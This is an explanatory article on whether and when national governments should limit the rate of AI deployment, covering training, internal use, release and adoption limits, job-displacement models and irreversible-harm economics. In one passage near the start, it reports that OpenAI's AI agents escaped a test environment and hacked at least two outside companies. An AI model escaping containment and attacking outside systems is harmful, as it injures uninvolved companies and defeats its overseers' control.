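# Should national governments limit the rate of AI deployment, and when?

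## What it means for a government to limit the rate of AI deployment

A government limits the rate of AI deployment when it sets a rule on how fast new AI systems may reach users and spread through the economy. Deployment consists of release, when a company makes a model available to people outside it, and adoption, when released models spread through firms, public services and jobs. Economists, officials and AI developers have argued for and against such rules. Much of the debate in 2026 is about an earlier stage, when companies build the models, so it matters which stage a proposal would slow.

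In late July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went to Washington and showed senators a forthcoming model. He was "not sure" whether OpenAI would release it, and said that this was part of what he had come to discuss, according to *The AI slowdown is coming*, an issue of Transformer's weekly newsletter on AI policy.

The government could let OpenAI release the model to everyone at once, in which case customers would benefit immediately, but so would criminals. It could instead require a staged release. Anthropic voluntarily did roughly this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, by releasing it first to selected organizations. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software in the first weeks, and that patching them became the bottleneck.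 That is a fair argument for giving defenders a head start. The government could also order a delay of, say, three months, but then every hospital and programmer with a good use for OpenAI's model would have to wait too.

Delaying a model's release also does not stop the company from using it internally. Anthropic used Mythos internally for about a month before the US government knew of it, as the policy specialist Dave Kasten points out in a comment reprinted in Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. The model behind them was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no rule on release would have applied to it.

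### Four points at which a government can set a rate

The earliest point at which a government could limit deployment is training, the calculation that turns data into a working model. The scale of training depends on compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity it uses. A frontier model, one at or near the highest capability reached so far, takes a great deal of compute to train. A government could cap the compute used in the largest training runs and raise the cap by a fixed percentage each year. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) quotes a similar suggestion from OpenAI, that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models".

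Once training ends, the company can run the model, which is called inference. It can sell access to customers, or its own researchers can use the model to speed up work on the next one. This internal use has grown quickly. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then speed up the work that follows. In its full form, an AI would design and develop its successor with no human involvement, which Anthropic says has not happened yet. A limit on use inside the laboratory would keep new models out of this loop for a while. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes that companies be allowed to use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. They could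 sell the same model to the public in the meantime.

The choice over Altman's model arose at public release. A US executive order introduced one limit at this stage in June 2026, a review period of up to 30 days before release, though it is mild and nominally voluntary.

Adoption is the last point and the one with the fewest worked-out proposals. A hypothetical cap might stop a large employer from handing more than a tenth of its customer-service jobs to AI in any one year. No government seems to have enacted a general cap of this kind, and some are promoting faster adoption. Rachel Reeves, the UK's finance minister, has said she wants Britain to have the fastest AI adoption in the G7. The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?* reports her remark alongside a US poll in which 60% of registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly and 6% thought it was moving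 too slowly.

The effect of a month's delay depends on where in the process it is imposed. If a company finishes a new model every three months and a regulator holds each one for 30 days before release, users get every model a month late but still get four a year, so the rate of deployment doesn't change. If the 30-day hold applies to use inside the laboratory, the delays can accumulate, because each model helps to build the next and every generation starts later than it otherwise would.

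On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each frontier-advancing model before using it to improve later ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The AI Futures Project put both steps into its forecasting model, and Lifland (2026) gives the results in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The six-week postponement, during which other research continued, delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. The 14-day wait, if it lasted through the whole period of rapid self-improvement, delays the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These estimates have wide uncertainty, and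 Lifland suspects that the figure for the postponement is a little low, but the 14-day wait still seems to delay progress several times as long as the postponement does.

### Rate limits, pauses, bans, licenses and standards

A rate limit caps how much AI may be scaled up in a given period, so work continues but more slowly. A pause stops some activity temporarily, and a ban forbids it with no set end. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has asked for both of the stricter measures. In 2023 it called for a six-month pause on training, and in 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it.

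The same rule can be a pause or a rate limit, depending on where the government sets the threshold. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on inference for outside customers. A 100% minimum would pause development by leaving no compute for training, while a 70% minimum would only limit its rate, because companies could continue development with the remaining 30%.

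People who want to pause AI and people who want to pace it often have little patience with each other's position. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and "pacing", the word most developers prefer, to not bolting a rocket engine onto the car (quoted by thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*). The critic Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), imagines the car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and argues that the driver has to stop, because slowing from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour is not enough. The two comparisons reflect a disagreement about what extra time is worth. Slowing down helps if researchers can use the time to find out where the danger is, but otherwise it only delays the disaster.

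Unlike all of these, a safety standard sets a condition on the model or the company, and a developer that meets it may go as fast as it likes. A license is a permission that the developer must get before it trains or releases a model. It need not slow anyone down either, but it becomes a rate limit when the agency approves models more slowly than developers produce them. An agency with only enough staff to examine four models a year has in effect set a limit of four a year, even if the statute sets none. A license can also limit the rate if the agency has no deadline for deciding on applications. A license that always arrives within 30 days, by contrast, mostly just moves the release date.

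Transformer predicted in July 2026 that the US would reach a slowdown by this route. It said the June order had already produced a "de-facto licensing regime" for release, and that controls on research inside the companies would follow. Each decision would look necessary when officials made it, and together the decisions would slow AI down without anyone having planned it. The forecast was rather confident, but the mechanism is plausible.

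### Why the question goes to national governments

A company that worries about its own models can slow down without waiting for a law, but other people may bear much of the harm if it doesn't. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face suffered from a test it had no part in. Economists call such harm an externality, a term for any harm or benefit to people other than the firm making the decision. A firm deciding whether to wait another month bears all of its own lost sales but only a fraction of the harm to others, so it will tend to wait less than they would like.

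Competition makes this worse. Everyone may be safer if all the laboratories slow down together, but whoever slows down alone risks losing, a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names in its title. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the six-week postponement "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic itself judges that a pause by one laboratory would change who the front-runner is and accomplish much less than a joint pause. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies, describes the same pressure on both companies and countries.

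Voluntary limits tend to include an exception for this reason. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* includes a proposal that each laboratory work out how fast it can safely advance and commit to going no faster, unless the commitment would make it fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. The exception is reasonable for a single firm, but if every firm can argue that some rival is less careful, none of them will slow down.

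AI firms could try to agree among themselves to slow deployment, but such an agreement between rivals would look a lot like a cartel. Altman has wondered how to pace development without it feeling like "collusion among the frontier labs", and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. A government can set one rule for every firm on its territory and punish those that break it. But it can't impose that rule on firms abroad, which is a serious weakness when the strongest rival may be one of them.

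Some people think AI companies have more freedom to slow down than they claim. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who has talked at length with the heads of the three leading laboratories, wrote in July 2026 that each of them can slow down all the others as well as itself. Presumably rivals race less hard when the leader slows down. If Irving is right, the companies could slow down a good deal before any law requires it, although nothing would oblige them to continue.

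### From the 2023 letter to the developers' own requests

The best-known early demand for a limit came in March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's open letter, which has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Developers and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols. The demand applied only to training, so existing products could have stayed on sale and spread as before.

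The companies kept training models. Amodei later wrote that a slowdown "made little sense" at the time, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

Another argument from the same year was more about the economy than safety. Prices, employment contracts, university courses and elections all take years to adjust to a new technology, perhaps five to ten years for something on the scale of ChatGPT. Supporters of this argument said that if a better model arrives three months after the last one, before society has absorbed the first, it adds disruption and hardly any benefit. They proposed a true rate limit on training, under which the compute in the largest training run would grow by no more than about 58% a year, or a doubling every 18 months. On that schedule GPT-4 would have come out in March 2029.

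Critics pointed out that firms do not adopt each model in turn. A company that adopts AI late starts with the best model available and gets fewer errors for about the same effort. Critics also noted that if benefits take years to arrive after a model's release, delaying the release delays the benefits.

The claim that rapid adoption can do damage still stands. The economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati, whose work The Irish Times discusses, argues that two economies can arrive at the same technology and still fare differently if firms in one adopt AI faster than workers can move to other jobs, because some of the damage is permanent. This argument holds even if the newer model is useful. It also supports limiting adoption rather than training, which the 2023 proposal would have limited. A cap on training is a blunt way to protect workers from models that are already on sale.

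In 2026 AI developers began to ask for limits. In June, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. The employees' statement followed in July, days after OpenAI disclosed the hacking incident, and Amodei called for slower progress in September. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry dismissed it as fearmongering. These requests are much weaker than the one in the 2023 letter. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and asks for speed limits in law. The requests also mainly concern development inside the companies. Executives are more impatient about adoption. Altman has called its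 pace "surprisingly slow", and Satya Nadella of Microsoft responded to the September proposal by saying that companies also need to spread AI's benefits faster.

Supporters of a government limit make three arguments. AI may eliminate jobs faster than workers can find new ones. Some harms appear only after a technology has spread, when nobody can reverse them. Safeguards are improving more slowly than the capabilities they are supposed to contain. Opponents reply that delay also harms people, including patients waiting for treatments that AI could help to find. They expect limits to protect the large firms that can afford to comply, and to concentrate power in those firms and in the state. They also doubt that a rival country would slow down in return.

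## The argument from the speed of job loss

If AI takes over the same jobs in two countries, people in the country where it happens faster can end up permanently worse off. People who lose their jobs need time to find new ones or train for them, and when too many are trying to do so at once, some give up. This is an argument for slowing adoption, and it is a reason to limit training only because stronger models may speed up adoption.

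Suppose, for illustration, that AI eliminates 10 million jobs and the rest of the economy can take on 1.5 million of the displaced workers each year. If the jobs disappear over ten years, one million people a year need new work, and all of them can find it. If the jobs disappear over two years, five million people a year compete for 1.5 million openings, and 7 million are still out of work by the end. It then takes another four years and eight months for all of them to find jobs.

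The calculation so far assumes that everyone eventually gets a job. Suppose instead that each year a tenth of the people waiting for work give up and never work again. The queue then clears about a year sooner, but only because some 1.7 million people have left it for good. If a twentieth give up each year, about 1 million leave. If the job losses are spread over ten years, nobody leaves, because nobody has to wait.

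Slowing deployment also helps only up to a point. At 1.5 million people a year, the economy in this example could absorb all 10 million in six years and eight months. A government that spread the job losses over ten years would delay any benefits of AI by about three more years without shortening anyone's wait for a new job.

### A model of the retraining queue

*Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) presents a formal model of this argument. The Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in Buenos Aires released it as a working paper in February, and the Inter-American Development Bank published its own version in April.

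He fixes the share of work that AI eventually takes over, at 35% in his main calculations, and varies only the speed. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as that work runs out. If *a* is the fraction of that work AI has taken over, *a* grows at a yearly rate of κ × *a* × (1 − *a*), where κ is the speed of adoption. Job losses peak at the halfway point, at a yearly rate of 0.35 × κ / 4 of the working-age population. Doubling the speed therefore doubles the peak rate of job loss but doesn't change the total.

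Everyone who loses a routine job joins a queue for retraining. Each year, 20% of the queue finishes retraining and moves into non-routine work, meaning work that AI can't do. Others become discouraged and leave the labor force permanently, at a yearly rate of 0.02 + 0.12*q* − 0.15*w*, but never less than zero. Here *q* is the number of people joining the queue divided by the number finishing retraining, and *w* is the non-routine wage divided by its starting level. If twice as many people join as finish, and the wage has fallen by 10%, people give up at a rate of 12.5% a year.

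The wage for non-routine work falls because retrained workers compete for a fixed set of tasks. When the number of non-routine workers rises by 10%, their wage drops by about 6%. Retraining thus helps the person who completes it, but it lowers pay for everyone else who does non-routine work and reduces what people still waiting to retrain can expect to gain.

Levy Yeyati compares a slow transition with a fast one. Everybody of working age is in the labor force at the start.

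| | Slow adoption (κ = 0.15) | Fast adoption (κ = 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Year in which job losses peak | 20 | 3 |
| Job losses at the peak, as a share of the working-age population per year | 1.3% | 8.8% |
| Final labor force participation | 93.2% | 85.3% |
| Final non-routine wage (start = 100) | 79.6 | 84.6 |

Fast adoption leaves labor force participation permanently eight percentage points lower than slower adoption does. It also reduces the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers, earlier and more steeply during the transition.

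For about 33 years, non-routine workers earn less under fast adoption because many retrained workers enter their jobs at once. After that they earn more, because so many people have given up that non-routine workers are scarce. (In the abstract, wages start higher under fast adoption and end lower, but that is the pattern for non-routine employment.) Looking only at wages in year 40 would therefore give a government the false impression that fast adoption had been good for workers.

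To find the best speed, Levy Yeyati adds up the economy's output over time, then subtracts a penalty for each year someone spends in the queue and one five times as large for each year someone spends permanently out of work. Faster adoption brings output forward, but the total gain from automation is fixed, so each further increase in speed adds less, while the penalties keep growing. In this model the best speed is κ = 0.36, at which 10.7% of the working-age population still eventually leaves work for good.

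Firms left to themselves automate faster than this. A company that automates a department doesn't bear the losses of other companies' former workers, who wait longer for new jobs, of people who never return to work, or of those already in non-routine jobs, whose wages fall. Economists usually recommend taxing activities that harm others in this way, which here would mean a tax on deployment, though a cap could also slow firms down.

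### How far to trust the model

The gap between the best speed and the market's is the number that matters most for policy, but it is the weakest in the paper. Levy Yeyati sets the market speed at 0.90 in his figures but calls that value illustrative. He estimates from business surveys that the actual speed is between 0.3 and 0.6. At the lower end of that range, firms would be adopting AI slightly too slowly. He also chooses the cost of permanent exit to make the model reproduce a gap between the two speeds, so the size of the gap can't count as a finding.

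He describes retraining capacity as finite, but in the model a constant fraction of the queue finishes each year, so doubling the queue doubles the number who finish. Congestion does harm only through discouragement. Because *q* compares the number of people joining with the number finishing, it peaks when the queue is growing fastest relative to its size and falls back close to 1 by the time the queue is longest. Real workers presumably care more about the queue's length. A fixed number of places, as in the example of the 10 million jobs, would match his description better and might make fast adoption look worse.

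Two other simplifications, by contrast, make the case for intervention look stronger. The main calculations leave out the rise in demand for non-routine workers that should follow when AI raises output. Levy Yeyati acknowledges that this omission exaggerates the fall in wages and the number of people who give up, and so overstates the case for intervention. The main calculations also leave out new kinds of jobs. He adds them in an extension, where faster job creation raises the best adoption speed and brings it closer to the market's.

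Another assumption in the model is that people who stop looking for work never return. The evidence for this comes mostly from trade. Parts of the US that faced competition from Chinese imports suffered job and wage losses for more than a decade, and many people left the labor force. That is a serious precedent, but it doesn't establish that everyone who stops looking has left for good, and someone who returned after eight years would still count as a permanent loss in the model.

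Wages alone hardly separate the two transitions. Over a century, non-routine workers as a group earn only 0.7% more under slow adoption, and fast adoption is ahead until about year 76. This comparison somewhat understates the case for slow adoption because it leaves out what routine workers earn while they still have their jobs. Most of the case against speed therefore rests on how many people leave work permanently and how much they lose by it. Age may also matter. *Too Old to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) finds that early adoption can be better than delay in an aging workforce, but only under demanding conditions.

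The mechanism is believable even without the numbers. If people need time to change jobs and some won't wait that long, losing the same number of jobs in fewer years will do lasting damage. Data is needed to tell whether any country is adopting AI fast enough for that.

### Proposals to phase AI in

*Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of the Indian government's Economic Survey for 2025-26, considers the problem for a country with a very large workforce. It warns that rapid deployment risks "displacing segments of the workforce faster than the economy can reabsorb them". It proposes an AI Economic Council and describes setting the pace of adoption as one of the council's most urgent responsibilities.

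The council would work with private firms on a ten-year plan for deployment, covering which jobs AI will affect, where job losses will concentrate, and how many jobs AI will automate or assist. It could sort uses of AI into "deploy now", "pilot" and "defer", depending on whether the data, skills, laws and labor market are ready for them. Companies would assess the effect on workers before deploying AI, and product registrations would help officials track how fast it was spreading.

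This would limit adoption one use at a time, without a numerical cap. But India's Economic Survey says only that the council "may be empowered" to classify uses, and it recommends introducing binding rules last, after the government has built up coordination and capacity. That order avoids locking in bad rules early, though the rules could come too late if jobs disappear as quickly as the same chapter warns they might.

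The chapter also warns that delaying adoption to protect jobs could leave firms stuck in a "low productivity equilibrium", where they fall behind and have no easy way to catch up. India's IT companies are an obvious case because they do a great deal of work for foreign clients, and the Economic Survey says those clients may no longer need them. A rule that slowed adoption inside India wouldn't stop an American insurer from replacing its Indian contractor with AI, and it might leave the contractor without a better service to offer.

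Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, made a related proposal at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. *Jamie Dimon says government should have power to intervene* (Umoh, 2026) reports that he warned of civil unrest if job losses came in sudden waves, and suggested that governments work with companies to phase automation in. That could include limits on mass layoffs, along with retraining, income assistance and help with relocation. He thought local negotiations would work better than sweeping federal mandates. Asked whether he would accept a government order against mass layoffs, Dimon said companies would agree "if we have to do that to save society".

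Dimon's example was the roughly two million commercial truck drivers in the US. If driverless trucks replaced them all at once, he said in remarks quoted by Computer Weekly, the drivers could go from earning $150,000 a year to $25,000. According to Fortune (2026), Dimon said in February that the benefits of driverless trucks, which include saving lives and fuel, don't outweigh the wider harm of eliminating those jobs all at once. That judgment is contestable, because delay would also harm the people whose lives the trucks would save.

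By July, Dimon was telling people to stop being "breathless" about job losses, arguing that technology has historically created new work, as Revell (2026) reports in *Dimon urges calm over fear about AI's impact on jobs*. He also does not expect anyone to slow AI itself, saying at Davos, "You're not going to slow it down." His proposal would limit layoffs, which is narrower than limiting adoption. A bank under such a rule could use as much AI as it liked as long as it kept its existing staff, and it could still stop hiring.

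### What the employment data show so far

*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, finds that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in occupations where AI can do more of the tasks, particularly among young people. Their rate of job loss hasn't risen relative to that of workers in other occupations, but people in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs. The problem therefore seems to be slower hiring, which a limit on layoffs would do little to fix. The comparison doesn't prove that AI is the cause, because higher interest rates hit some of the same office and technology jobs in those years.

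*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found similar evidence in monthly payroll data through September 2025 from ADP, the largest US provider of payroll software. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in AI-exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to other occupations, after the researchers controlled for shocks to individual firms. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The changes were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than assisting with it, and the results held when the researchers excluded technology companies. India's Economic Survey cites the study as evidence that exposed and unexposed workers differ only slightly, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% decline.

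Unemployment among recent US college graduates did not spike in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. It also didn't rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without a degree. The paper uses data from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of households. Its findings are evidence against the claim that AI is shutting young people out of work altogether.

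They then added people who had dropped out of the official count but said they wanted a job, the nearest equivalent in the data to discouraged workers. This raised the graduates' unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but the rate again showed no statistically significant increase in 2026. The survey reaches relatively few recent graduates each month, so it could miss a modest rise in unemployment, though probably not a collapse in employment.

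These findings don't necessarily conflict. A graduate who can't get a job in software may find one in another field, which counts as reabsorption even if the new job pays less and makes little use of the degree.

Evidence on pay is thinner. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude. It reports a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. By contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms adjusted mostly through employment rather than pay. The Apollo wage result comes mainly from the lowest-paid workers, whose wages had risen unusually fast just after the pandemic, so some of the slowdown may be unrelated to AI.

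Economists disagree about what the national job figures show. The US lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, yet the unemployment rate fell to 4.0%. It fell because about 178,000 people left the labor force that month, and the labor force shrank by 1 million over the year, as Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. One economist called the report "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wants a job has one, while another called it "shockingly weak" and described a labor market with little hiring and little firing.

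Low hiring and a shrinking labor force are consistent with discouraged workers giving up, but also with retirement or lower immigration. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to interest rates and inflation. The November figures do show a practical problem with tying a limit on AI deployment to the unemployment rate, which can fall because people have stopped looking for work.

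The number of workers needed to produce each unit of output may be falling gradually. The Economic Survey analyzes employment in US professional, business and information services from March 2016 to July 2025. After December 2022, when generative AI tools became widely known, employment in these industries responded less to economic growth than before. The rest of the private sector showed no comparable change. The analysis found no sudden drop in employment and does not establish that AI was responsible for the change, but its findings are consistent with a gradual decline.

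None of this is close to the scale of job loss in the model. At Levy Yeyati's best speed, about 3% of the working-age population would lose their jobs in the peak year, which in the US means more than 6 million people. Employers attributed about 55,000 job cuts to AI in 2025, according to figures from the recruiting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in *JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon says he welcomes government ban on mass-firing people* (Fore, 2026). That count leaves out jobs that companies decided not to fill, but there would have to be millions of them to close the gap.

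The evidence indicates that some displaced workers, mostly young ones in occupations exposed to AI, are taking longer to find new jobs. It doesn't show that workers across the US economy are losing jobs faster than they find new ones. Much of the data is already old, though. The payroll records end in September 2025, and AI agents have become far more capable since then.

### Retraining and income support without a limit

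Instead of limiting adoption, governments can help workers by paying for retraining, supporting their incomes while they look for work, or offering wage insurance, which covers part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty about the pace of job loss is no excuse for failing to help workers today. This approach has a clear advantage over a cap when nobody knows how bad the losses will be. If they turn out to be small, a cap will have needlessly held back useful technology, while a retraining program can still help people who lose their jobs for other reasons.

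Levy Yeyati's model is the best formal case for slowing adoption, but he leans toward better retraining instead, and describes the task for policy as "not a speed limit but a coordination problem". Better retraining shortens the queue of workers waiting to retrain, which raises the speed at which adoption does the most good. He would have governments invest in retraining and then let adoption accelerate. Companies that retrain their own staff help even more directly, because those workers never join the public queue.

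The difficulty is having the programs ready before the jobs disappear. In the case where 10 million jobs disappear in two years and a tenth of those waiting for work give up each year, about 1.7 million people would leave work for good if the economy could absorb 1.5 million a year. If it could absorb 3 million a year from the start, that number would fall to about 0.6 million. If the extra capacity arrived only after the two years were up, the number would fall only to 1.2 million, so more than half of the benefit comes from having the programs ready beforehand.

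The US has a poor record of helping displaced workers. Dimon calls Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for people who lost jobs or pay to offshoring, "incredibly poorly done". A new program for people who lose jobs to AI would need teachers, courses and employers willing to hire the trainees, and by the time they finish, AI may be able to do the jobs they trained for.

Governments can send people money faster than they can set up programs to help them find work. In 2020 the US government began sending out pandemic payments within weeks of passing the law. Fore notes that Elon Musk and Sam Altman have both predicted some form of universal income as AI takes over more work. But income support doesn't get anyone a job, and wage insurance only pays people who have already found one.

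Supporters of a limit can fairly say that this is why adoption has to slow in the meantime. But a government that runs retraining badly might not be much better at deciding which employers may automate which jobs. It would also need inspectors, data and an appeals process before it could start, so a limit would take time to set up too.

The two policies would work best together. In the example, a government could hold job losses to 1.5 million a year for two years while it doubled the number of people the economy can absorb each year, and then let losses rise to 3 million a year. All 10 million jobs would be gone in four years and four months, without displaced workers having to wait for new ones.

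## The argument from harms that appear late and cannot be undone

Some harms from AI could take years to notice, unlike job losses, which statistical agencies count every month. If AI tutors made children worse at writing, schools might not find out until those children were much older, and by then the schools might find it hard to do without the tutors. A government that expects harms like this has a reason to slow deployment even while everything seems to be going well.

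People can learn about a technology's harms by using it more widely, which reveals problems, or by waiting while researchers study it and its effects on early users develop. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, call these learning by doing and learning by waiting. Learning by doing risks spreading something dangerous that nobody can take back, while learning by waiting delays any benefits.

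### A two-period example

Suppose AI has an 80% chance of being safe and a 20% chance of being harmful. In each of two periods, full deployment raises social welfare by 10 if AI is safe and lowers it by 30 if AI is harmful. Nobody can withdraw AI after deploying it, and a benefit in the second period counts as much as one in the first.

Full deployment is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 per period on average, so deploying fully from the start is worth 4 over two periods.

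The government could instead allow only a fifth of full deployment in the first period, which is worth 0.4 in that period. Suppose this also reveals whether AI is safe. If it is, the government allows full deployment in the second period, which adds 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. If it isn't, society cannot undo the fifth already deployed, which subtracts 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 on average. The total is 0.4 + 8 − 1.2 = 7.2.

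Waiting through the first period is worth 8 if time alone reveals the truth, because the government then deploys AI only if it is safe. If only use reveals the truth, a government that waits to find out never deploys AI and gets nothing. (It could give up and deploy AI blindly in the second period, for an average of 2.)

A firm that gets the whole benefit but bears only a third of the harm would lose 10 per period from harmful AI instead of 30.

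| | Value to society | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy fully at once | 4 | 12 |
| Deploy a fifth, then expand only if AI is safe | 7.2 | 8.8 |
| Wait, if time alone reveals the truth | 8 | 8 |
| Wait for the truth, if only use reveals it | 0 | 0 |

The firm rushes, although it knows the odds as well as the government does. Once deployment in the first period passes a fifth of the full level, society loses 0.4 and the firm gains 0.4 with each additional tenth.

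If the government could withdraw AI after the first period, deploying fully at once would be worth 10 to society, more than any of the cautious options. Caution is better in this example only because deployment is permanent and the government can learn something before deploying. Quasi-option value is economists' term for the value of what a decision-maker learns by putting off an irreversible decision. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in 1974, as did Claude Henry, and environmental economists use it for decisions such as whether to clear a forest. In this example it is 4, the difference in value between waiting for time to reveal the truth and deploying at once. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* adds that delay gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved.

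### Why adoption might start slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. They study how fast a technology should be adopted, not how fast it should be trained or released. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors can't switch back.

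In this model, people learn only by waiting. If a disaster is coming, it has the same chance of arriving each year, so each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming. In the paper's numerical example, that probability starts at 20%, and a coming disaster takes an average of 20 years to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years it is about 3%.

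A sector should switch to the new technology once

gain this year > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly chance that it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. Their product starts at 0.5% a year. The loss if stuck is all the future output that the old technology would have produced, plus all future damage in excess of the new technology's output.

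Sectors where a disaster would do little damage pass this test first, and more dangerous ones pass it as μ falls. Once μ is small, it halves about every 14 years, and each halving roughly doubles the damage a disaster could do in a sector that still passes. Adoption therefore starts slowly and accelerates later, when people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

More surprisingly, technology that improves faster may call for slower adoption. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2% a year to 2.6%, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%. Damage grows with capability, so a sector that cannot stop using a fast-improving technology suffers more. Delay also matters less when growth is fast, because most of the benefits lie far in the future.

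Faster growth in a technology is a reason to wait longer only in dangerous sectors. By Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, the safest sectors should adopt the faster-growing technology after about 9 years and the slower-growing one after about 18, because the faster one becomes worth having sooner. Waiting longer also makes sense only if the possible damage is at least as large as everything the sector produces with the new technology. If the damage is smaller, faster growth means adoption should be faster.

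The 60-year figure deserves little weight. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4% a year, barely more than the 3.8% at which the damage grows. At those rates, permanent damage is worth 500 times its first-year amount, compared with 71 times when growth is 2.6%. With a discount rate of 6%, the multiples would be much closer, at about 45 and 29. Their model also starts the new technology at the same quality as the old one, so at first nobody gains by switching. Real adoption is already far ahead of the model's path. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week.

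Firms in this model adopt too early for the same reason as the firm in the two-period example. A single rule for all sectors can delay adoption, but it can't correct the order in which sectors adopt. Firms adopt first where they have least to lose, which may not be where society has least to lose. Acemoglu and Lensman mention AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A uniform tax on AI might deter a hospital, which pays for many of its own mistakes, but not a platform. Such a tax can fully correct the problem only if the sectors most dangerous to society are also the most dangerous to the firms in them.

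They suggest letting firms in low-damage sectors adopt AI freely while barring firms in high-damage sectors from adopting it until a set date, by which time a disaster will seem less likely. In their model, some policy of this kind always improves on leaving firms alone. The regulator would need at least a rough idea of which uses are dangerous. A cap on training can't separate dangerous uses from safe ones, because the same model may be used in a hospital and on a social network.

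### When only use reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn equally fast however many sectors adopt the technology. They argue that people can recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread, though they acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls their assumption "lab learning" and shows how much it matters. In his own model, the chance of discovering a real harm equals the level of adoption as a share of full adoption, so a government that allows no adoption learns nothing, however long it waits.

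If adoption is reversible, the argument favors deploying sooner. With the numbers from the two-period example, a government that could withdraw AI later should deploy it fully at once as long as the chance of harm is below 40%. Between 25% and 40%, it would expect to lose in the first period, but deployment would still be worthwhile because it would reveal whether AI is harmful.

If adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn can make a government more or less cautious, depending on how likely it thinks harm is to begin with. In the example, a government that sees a 20% chance of harm would deploy AI fully if it couldn't learn, but would start with two thirds of full deployment if it could learn in the way Gans describes. At 27%, it wouldn't deploy AI at all if it couldn't learn, but would start with about 45% of full deployment if it could.

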